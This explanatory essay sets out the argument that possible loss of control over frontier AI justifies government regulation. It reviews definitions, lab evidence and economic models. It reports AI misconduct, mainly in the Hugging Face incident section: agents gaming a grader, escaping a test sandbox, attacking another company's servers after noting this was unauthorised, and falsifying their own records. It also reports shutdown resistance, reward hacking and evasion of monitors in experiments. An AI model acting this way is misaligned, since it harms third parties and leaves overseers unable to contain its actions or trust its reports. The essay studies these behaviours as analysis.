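# Why loss of control over frontier AI is cited as a reason for governing its development

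## What is loss of control, and how does it become an argument for government action?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry in the early decades of computing. Many researchers, some heads of AI companies and some governments now hold that developers could lose control of their most capable systems, and that governments should therefore have a say in how companies build them.

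Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike software with a single job, such as recommending videos, a general-purpose model can write code, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Only a few companies build frontier models, partly because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, meaning software that carries out a task over many steps, with tools and internet access and little supervision. When an agent goes wrong, it can delete files, spend money or break into a computer, whereas a chatbot only produces bad text. This is a large part of why control has become a practical question.

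### What counts as losing control

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The second condition excludes most of what goes wrong with AI today, since somebody can usually switch the system off. The definition does include cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether such cases counted.

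Other bodies leave recovery out of the definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, describes a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar wording. Stix and colleagues note that the EU wording, read literally, would already cover an AI system that cheats on a test, though they doubt that its drafters meant that. Some of the disagreement over whether people have "already" lost control comes from this difference in definitions. The narrower definition, which does consider recovery, matters more for policy. If a failure is easy to reverse, the product can be fixed afterwards, but a failure that nobody can reverse is a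 reason to act before it happens.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In *active* loss of control, the system evades or opposes human oversight, for instance by disabling a monitor or copying itself to another computer. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes meaningless. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as the causes of passive loss. For example, an electricity company might let an AI system forecast demand, then set prices, then plan repairs, until no employee could run the grid without it. The company would have lost control gradually, without the system ever resisting oversight. The distinction matters for designing rules because testing a model before release might catch a tendency to evade monitoring,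 but could hardly catch thousands of organisations gradually coming to defer to AI.

Most of the policy debate is about the active form. Bengio and colleagues list three things that would all have to be present for it to occur:

- **Capability.** The system can hide its behaviour from monitors, plan and act over long periods, and frustrate attempts to stop it.
- **Propensity.** It actually tends to use those abilities against human control.
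- **Environment.** People have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opening. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

These terms describe what a system does, without implying that it is conscious. Some experts think that human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

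### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues tried to distinguish between cases as different as an AI agent buying the wrong thing and one ending civilisation. They read 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

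*Deviation* is the mildest degree. A user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item without asking. This was annoying but easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually stop, perhaps only with great effort or expense. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically while engineers struggle to take the systems offline. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and total, and human extinction is the obvious example.

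Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation is not loss of control. They put the lower boundary of loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level emergencies.

Stix and colleagues had no separate way to measure persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes, and their two-dimensional chart in effect shows a single scale of damage. The count of scenarios also reflects what authors have chosen to write about, so it doesn't indicate how likely the scenarios are. It does show that most of the concrete scenarios are disasters that humanity survives, so finding extinction far-fetched is not enough to dismiss concerns about loss of control.

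### How it differs from misuse and from ordinary faults

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. They place active loss of control among the malfunctions. In malicious use, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The obvious defence against malicious use is to stop the user, but loss of control can happen even when every user and developer means well. The categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape its controls, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of them.

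Misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, distinguishes loss of control from an ordinary fault. The UN panel contrasts two kinds of failure in its September 2026 brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands the request or makes a random mistake, and a more competent system will do so less often. But more competence can make things worse when a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's.

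Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that shows how such a goal can arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could navigate well but had learned the wrong goal, and better navigation would not have fixed that.

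Stix and colleagues argue that even without misalignment, a malfunction could trigger loss of control if the system already had enough access to important infrastructure. They add that such malfunctions might continue even if someone solved misalignment.

### The argument in six premises

Loss of control over AI became front-page news in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that during a test its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reported that leading US companies had suggested they might voluntarily slow down, and that some experts and officials had replied that this was not good enough and governments should impose restrictions. In September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents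 Advance*. President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes".

The case for restrictions comes in many versions, but nearly all of them rely on something like these steps:

1. Developers could lose control of frontier AI systems, with severe and perhaps irreversible results.
2. Developers cannot yet rule this out.
3. It is reasonable to act before there is proof that it will happen.
4. Competition leads companies to do too little about the danger.
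5. Courts and insurance, which make companies pay for harm afterwards, cannot fill the gap.
6. Governments can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Therefore governments should shape how companies develop frontier AI, and should do so before harm occurs.

Premises 1 to 3 give reasons for someone to act, and premises 4 to 6 give reasons why it should be the government. A person can accept one half without the other. Someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks companies have enough reason of their own to avoid it will reject premise 4 and see no need for a regulator. Someone who thinks regulators would understand too little or act too late will reject premise 6.

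Premises 1, 2 and 5 are factual, although premise 1 is a forecast that nobody can check in advance. On premise 2, Bengio and colleagues say that mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a measurable standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Their support for premise 5 is weaker, because they say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, not that it cannot. The uncertainty arises because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread among developers, application builders and users.

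Premise 3 is a value judgement about how much risk a society should run and which mistake it would rather make. Early action may entrench rules that do not work or even do harm, while waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" but do not resolve it, since their remit excludes policy recommendations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in the introduction to its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that it also makes no recommendations and gives no probability for severe loss of control. So a reader could accept every finding in both documents and still oppose regulation without contradiction.

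Premises 4 and 6 each combine a factual claim with a value judgment. It is a factual question whether a company that delays a release for more testing loses customers to a less careful rival, but whether companies therefore do *too little* depends on how much would be enough. Similarly, researchers can study whether a licensing rule lowers the risk, but calling its cost "acceptable" means weighing that reduction against useful products that arrive later or never.

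Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, covered most of these steps in a speech of a few minutes to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and say they are locked in a race. He granted that the future is uncertain and based his argument on the severity of what could happen. He concluded that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, under licences like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

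The one difference between his version and the list is that he treats insurance as part of the remedy, and wants compulsory liability insurance as well as licences. He also named loss of control as one of three threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power, so his proposal does not depend on loss of control alone.

### An early version: *Frontier AI Regulation*

The policy conclusion is older than the incidents of 2026. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues worked it out in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose the word "could" because they did not think the models of 2023 had such abilities, but wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew whether the next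 ones did. They gave three reasons why these models needed their own rules.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and may not find out even after release. For example, users discovered that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

The "deployment safety problem" is that nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably once it is in use. Developers struggle to specify the behavior they want, users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and whether a request is harmful can depend on whether it comes from an advertiser or a propagandist.

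The "proliferation problem" is that dangerous abilities can spread quickly once a model exists, because a model costs far more to create than to run. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMa. Within a week, users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several public websites.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded from this that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They proposed safety standards, powers for regulators to see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They also warned against overregulation.

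Loss of control had a fairly small part in Anderljung and colleagues' case for regulation. Evading human control was one of their four examples of a dangerous ability, alongside helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, mass-producing disinformation and carrying out cyberattacks. They thought it unclear whether models would develop in that direction, but "rash to dismiss the possibility". The proliferation problem is mainly about misuse, and much of their case would still hold if loss of control were impossible.

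They were also less sure of some premises than later advocates have been. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager defended preliminary measures despite uncertainty (premise 3), but left open whether liability for harm could sometimes replace regulation (premise 5). They worried about regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They also acknowledged that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called readers' resulting suspicion "healthy".

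### Three frames

Anderljung and colleagues wrote about public safety, but politicians often discuss the same systems as a source of growth or national power. Even a single speaker may use more than one description. A week before he asked the Security Council for licences like those in medicine, Bengio told the news agency AFP that AI is an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons", as The Straits Times reported in *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. Such a description, or *frame*, determines what counts as the threat, who is responsible for dealing with it and which tools seem natural.

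In the safety frame, the threat is harm from the AI system itself, responsibility falls first on its developer, and the tools are testing, standards and licences. In the economic frame, the threat is lost growth or a lost market, companies make most decisions, and the preferred tools are investment, competition and light rules. In the security frame, the threat is a hostile state or group that gains an advantage through AI, the national government is in charge, and the typical tools are export controls, secrecy and protection against theft.

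## What evidence is there that developers can lose control of their systems?

Nobody has yet seen loss of control in the full sense, so the evidence for premises 1 and 2 is indirect. Researchers have tested models in the laboratory for the abilities and tendencies a system would need to escape control. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which their agents had done unwanted things on other people's computers.

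### Laboratory evidence up to mid-2025

In October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the first systematic attempt to grade the laboratory evidence. They looked only at active loss of control by a system that seeks power, meaning that it gathers resources and resists interference because these help with almost any goal. They took eight properties that would contribute to this from earlier accounts of how it could happen, then picked 19 studies that had tested AI models for at least one of them. Several studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to judge.

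They judged each pair on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property at all. For example, a model that recognises a test may understand its situation, or may just have seen the questions during training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Three authors separately rated each pair on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used. A fixed rule then turned these ratings into a verdict. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the evidence made the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study's findings went against it. Two or more ratings of "reasonable" made it "highly plausible" or "highly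 implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies on each property and checked how the verdict would change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict | Strict to lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and pursues goals without step-by-step instruction | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
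| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Gets a high score in a way that the designers did not intend | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
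| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and whether it is in a test | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs in others to get what it wants | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Quite different experiments are cited as evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour. In a study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models through staged crises, and models acted to avoid being shut down. However, the scenarios made a harmful action the only way for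 a model to keep its goal, so the models may have been solving the puzzle they were given.

Two studies of autonomous replication reached opposite conclusions. Three studies found evidence that AI systems have situational awareness, and three found evidence against it, including the best-designed study in the review.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that there is evidence for the property but the evidence has serious flaws. The label is not a probability, so it does not mean "probably not". The researchers also did not calculate an overall figure for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties would combine.

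No study was rated "reasonable" on external validity. This may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test of whether a system can escape would mean giving it a real chance to do so. Developers therefore cannot use artificial tests to prove that a system is safe, which supports premise 2, nor can advocates of regulation use them to prove that it is dangerous.

The grading was fairly rough. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and nearly four fifths of their individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so the scale did little to distinguish the studies. All three had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. The verdicts were modest even though both factors would tend to push them upwards.

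The review's age is a more serious limitation. It covers models only up to mid-2025, about a year older than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it cannot show that today's models lack a given property. Uuk and colleagues ask policymakers to treat it as a baseline for monitoring rather than an upper limit on the risk.

### A risk score for 13 models

A month later, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, reported tests of 13 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tried to combine separate warning signs into one number, which Uuk and colleagues had avoided doing.

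Their starting point was an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct takes a motive, an ability and weak supervision. They measured three matching factors with 29 tasks:

- *misaligned motive*, which includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear);
- *harm-enabling capability*, which covers acting autonomously, carrying out cyberattacks and knowing about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
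- *monitoring evasion*, which includes deception, sabotage and recognising that someone is watching.

The overall score is motive × capability × evasion. A hypothetical model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12 overall. A model with no misaligned motive would score zero, however capable it was.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. To test whether these scores predict failures, Huang and colleagues ran each model through 400 simulated cases in a closed environment. They counted a failure only when the model completed a harmful objective and got past an AI monitor. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios as well as whole models.

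The most capable models did not always score highest. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, for example, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. The models were generally good at recognising that someone was monitoring them, averaging 0.71, but they seldom acted on it, averaging 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for deliberately underperforming on tests. The 0.71 average is also a reason for caution about the older verdict that situational awareness is "weakly implausible". The two papers used different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the verdict may well be out of date for newer models.

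A score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control. Huang and colleagues consider the scores too low to enable loss of control, but nobody has established what score would be dangerous. The correlation of 0.84 is based on only 13 models, and some correlation is expected because the researchers built the simulated cases from the same components as the score.

The test cases also tended to encourage the behavior they were testing for. In one, the agent's instructions were to keep a hidden copy of a dangerous file, so a "failure" partly reflected willingness to follow harmful instructions. A developer could still use the score to decide which models need closer attention, but it gives much less information about how a model would behave in situations that weren't designed to make it fail.

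### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked another company without being asked to. OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what followed.

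On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could find it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and some agents assigned tasks to others. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet. The next day, agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

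Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it went public on 21 July, although no law required it to.

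The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many of the ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had at first believed that they wanted the answers. The agents thought the grader would check whether they had used the intended method, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

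Agents wrote in their reasoning logs that the attack was outside their task or unauthorised, and then carried on, so ignorance does not explain the behaviour. A few refused to take part. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases the investigators saw, the falsifications were meant to fool the grader rather than a human.

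The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one and obtained limited private data. They had also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI and used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

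OpenAI has described the incident in increasingly serious terms. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. By late August, the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold.

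### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. Their report is much better evidence than a company's own account, but it has large gaps.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. They could not run the research model that had led the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions.

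The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception.

Their remit did not cover some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. There is therefore good outside evidence of what the agents did that week, but little about why they were disposed to do it or how likely it is to happen again.

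The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

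### A first real case, or lax security?

Some observers see the Hugging Face incident as the first real example of what researchers had warned about. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked in Booth's article what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

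Others see a security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI had not truly sealed this one off. She used to audit high-risk systems, including some in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) similarly argues for distinguishing what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

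The security reading has considerable merit, because a more careful company would probably have prevented this particular incident. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

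Turning off a filter does not by itself explain why a model would attack a company unrelated to its task. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI blames misalignment as well as weak safeguards, and found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

There are also reasons to be cautious about its reassuring figures. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so it is not surprising that the improved version would have caught this incident. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time, because a single agent's message was enough to get the others started. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before, and that it was impossible to fix every weakness a creative AI might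 find. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

The two readings are compatible. The agents had a tendency to cheat by any available means, and OpenAI gave them an opportunity to do so. The incident supports premise 2 on either reading, because one of the best-funded developers in the world did not contain its agents and did not notice for a week. The readings do imply different remedies. If the main problem was security, much of the solution is known engineering that a company can be made to adopt, but if it was the agents' tendencies, part of the solution does not exist yet.

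### Why this case was recoverable

OpenAI did not lose control under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, because recovery was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It arguably did lose control for several days under the UN panel's looser definition, since it could not constrain agents whose activity it had not understood. Neither company has disclosed anything that suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion, the threshold at which Stix and colleagues count an event as loss of control.

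OpenAI was able to regain control for several reasons. The agents ran on its computers, so it could end their runs. They used some computing power and storage elsewhere, but OpenAI reported no case of a model copying itself to outside machines and continuing there. Their goal was a better test score, which gave them little reason to continue after the test ended. No hospital or power grid depended on them, so OpenAI lost little besides research time by switching them off.

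For loss of control to be irreversible, the system would have to keep running on computers its developer could not reach, hide long enough to become very hard to remove, or hold a position in which shutting it down would itself be a disaster. Autonomous replication matters a great deal here, and Uuk and colleagues found the evidence on it contradictory. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents can break out, work together and attack real targets, but much weaker evidence that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

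### Why experts disagree about the likelihood

Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret the systems' behaviour. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Summerfield and others, who compare research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They worry that AI researchers, too, read human-like intentions into striking anecdotes without proper controls. A model that resists shutdown in a story may be playing the role the story suggests. The Hugging Face incident weakens this objection because nobody had given the agents a role in which they attacked another company. The objection still has some force, since the agents may have been pursuing a test score very persistently without any wider plan.

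People also differ on how much weight to give theory. The main theoretical argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system will tend to seek both. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for idealised agents that learn from rewards, showing that for most reward functions the best strategy keeps many options open. It is unclear whether real language models resemble those agents. Uuk and colleagues point out that weak results from mid-2025 models do not refute the theory, because the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. That is true, but it also means that people who doubt the theory may have to wait a long time for a decisive test.

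People who accept the same argument can still assign very different probabilities to its conclusion. In a 2025 paper that Uuk and colleagues summarise, Leonard Dung makes a four-step argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100: AI capable of doing so is feasible, someone will build it, it will be misaligned, and it will try to disempower humanity. If one reader gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and another gives each step 50%, the first arrives at about 66% and the second at about 6%. There are no past cases against which to check either estimate.

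Finally, experts disagree about whether safeguards will keep up. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which wants the US to prepare for human-level AI, told Booth that even best practices may not be good enough, whereas Khlaaf says AI companies have not yet adopted the practices of other dangerous industries. Uuk and colleagues expect safety work to fall behind unless someone intervenes, because research on capabilities gets far more money. Huang and colleagues are more hopeful. They retrained one model against its particular weaknesses and told the monitor what to look out for. In their simulations, this reduced how often the model completed its harmful objective undetected from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability.

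## Is it reasonable to act before the danger is proven?

People who agree about what happened at Hugging Face can still give estimates of the chance of permanent loss of control that differ by a factor of a hundred. Governments have to choose a policy despite this disagreement, because leaving companies alone is also a policy. Premise 3 is that it can be reasonable to act before there is proof. Whether acting early is reasonable depends partly on how a government should decide when it doesn't know the odds. There are three common approaches to making such decisions.

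One approach is to compare *expected costs and benefits*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Another is *precaution*, which gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Bengio makes a much stricter demand, that developers show a system is safe before they train it, so uncertainty would itself be a reason to stop. The third approach is *waiting to learn*, which means putting off costly steps because better evidence will be available later.

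### A rule for acting now

A simple rule combines the first approach with the third. A government should act now if

p × r × L > C

- **p** is the chance that people lose control for good before researchers settle how dangerous the systems are.
- **r** is the share of that risk that the policy removes.
- **L** is the loss.
- **C** is the cost of the policy, including benefits of AI that arrive later because of it.

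The probability p covers only the period before researchers settle the question, because a government that waits can still act afterwards.

Suppose that losing control of frontier AI would cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and that a testing requirement would remove 10% of the risk at a cost of $20 billion. If the probability of losing control is 1%, the requirement prevents an expected loss of $100 billion, five times its cost. If the probability is 0.01%, it prevents an expected loss of only $1 billion and is not worth having. The requirement breaks even at a probability of 0.2%.

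The figures are invented, but changing them shows what people disagree about. A long pause in development might cost $1 trillion, compared with $20 billion for testing. If the pause also removed 10% of the risk, p would have to exceed 10% to justify it, so someone who puts p at 1% can consistently support testing and oppose a pause. The loss could also be far more than $100 trillion. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so if everyone died, the loss for the American population alone would be about $3,400 trillion. Even a p of 0.01% would then justify spending $20 billion on testing.

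The least certain number may be r, because nobody has measured how much any rule reduces the risk of losing control. If a rule only moved development to a less careful country, r would be negative and no value of p could justify the rule.

Taking precautions against AI still requires a judgement about probability. Restricting AI has its own worst cases, such as a cure that arrives too late for millions of patients, so someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count.

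### What irreversibility adds

Waiting is worth more when a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of bringing $150 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Releasing it now is worth $35 billion on average (0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000). If a year of testing would reveal whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefits to $140 billion, testing first is worth $126 billion on average (0.9 × 140). The extra $91 billion comes from keeping the option not to release the technology. Economists call this *option value*.

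If the company could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble, it would limit the damage to $50 billion. Releasing the technology immediately would then be worth $130 billion, and the year of testing would no longer pay for itself.

Concern about mistakes that are hard to undo favours caution in building systems that people might permanently lose control of, but also in making laws. The officials who run a licensing system and the companies that have paid to comply with it may resist its repeal. The economist Robin Hanson argues that regulation tends to keep growing once it begins. The advice to wait until we know more can therefore support slower AI development or slower regulation, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo. A bad law can do damage for decades, but a legislature can repeal it or give it an expiry date from the start, whereas extinction is permanent.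 This favours early action as long as the chance of a permanent disaster is more than negligible.

Some measures leave governments free to either act or wait. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build up their capacity to govern AI now, whether or not they are optimistic about the technology. This is sensible and relatively cheap. However, Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI is possible, and building expertise does not reduce risk until governments use it.

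### Weighing growth against catastrophe

Some economists have tried to compare the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction on a single scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The 1% annual risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should carry on. A 2% annual risk would cost 12%, which is more than the gain, so the best choice would be never to start.

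As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption. With an annual risk of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the parameter γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling.

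| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting. With γ at 2 or more, even unlimited wealth would not justify a large risk, because people would already be close to the ceiling. Jones finds that large risks can still be acceptable if AI helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the lives at risk. He also points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and may reasonably accept more danger than rich people, which makes it hard to choose one level of risk for the whole world.

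Jones says that his annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so a government cannot use his model to decide what to do. But a small difference in risk may matter a great deal. In the model, when γ is 1, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

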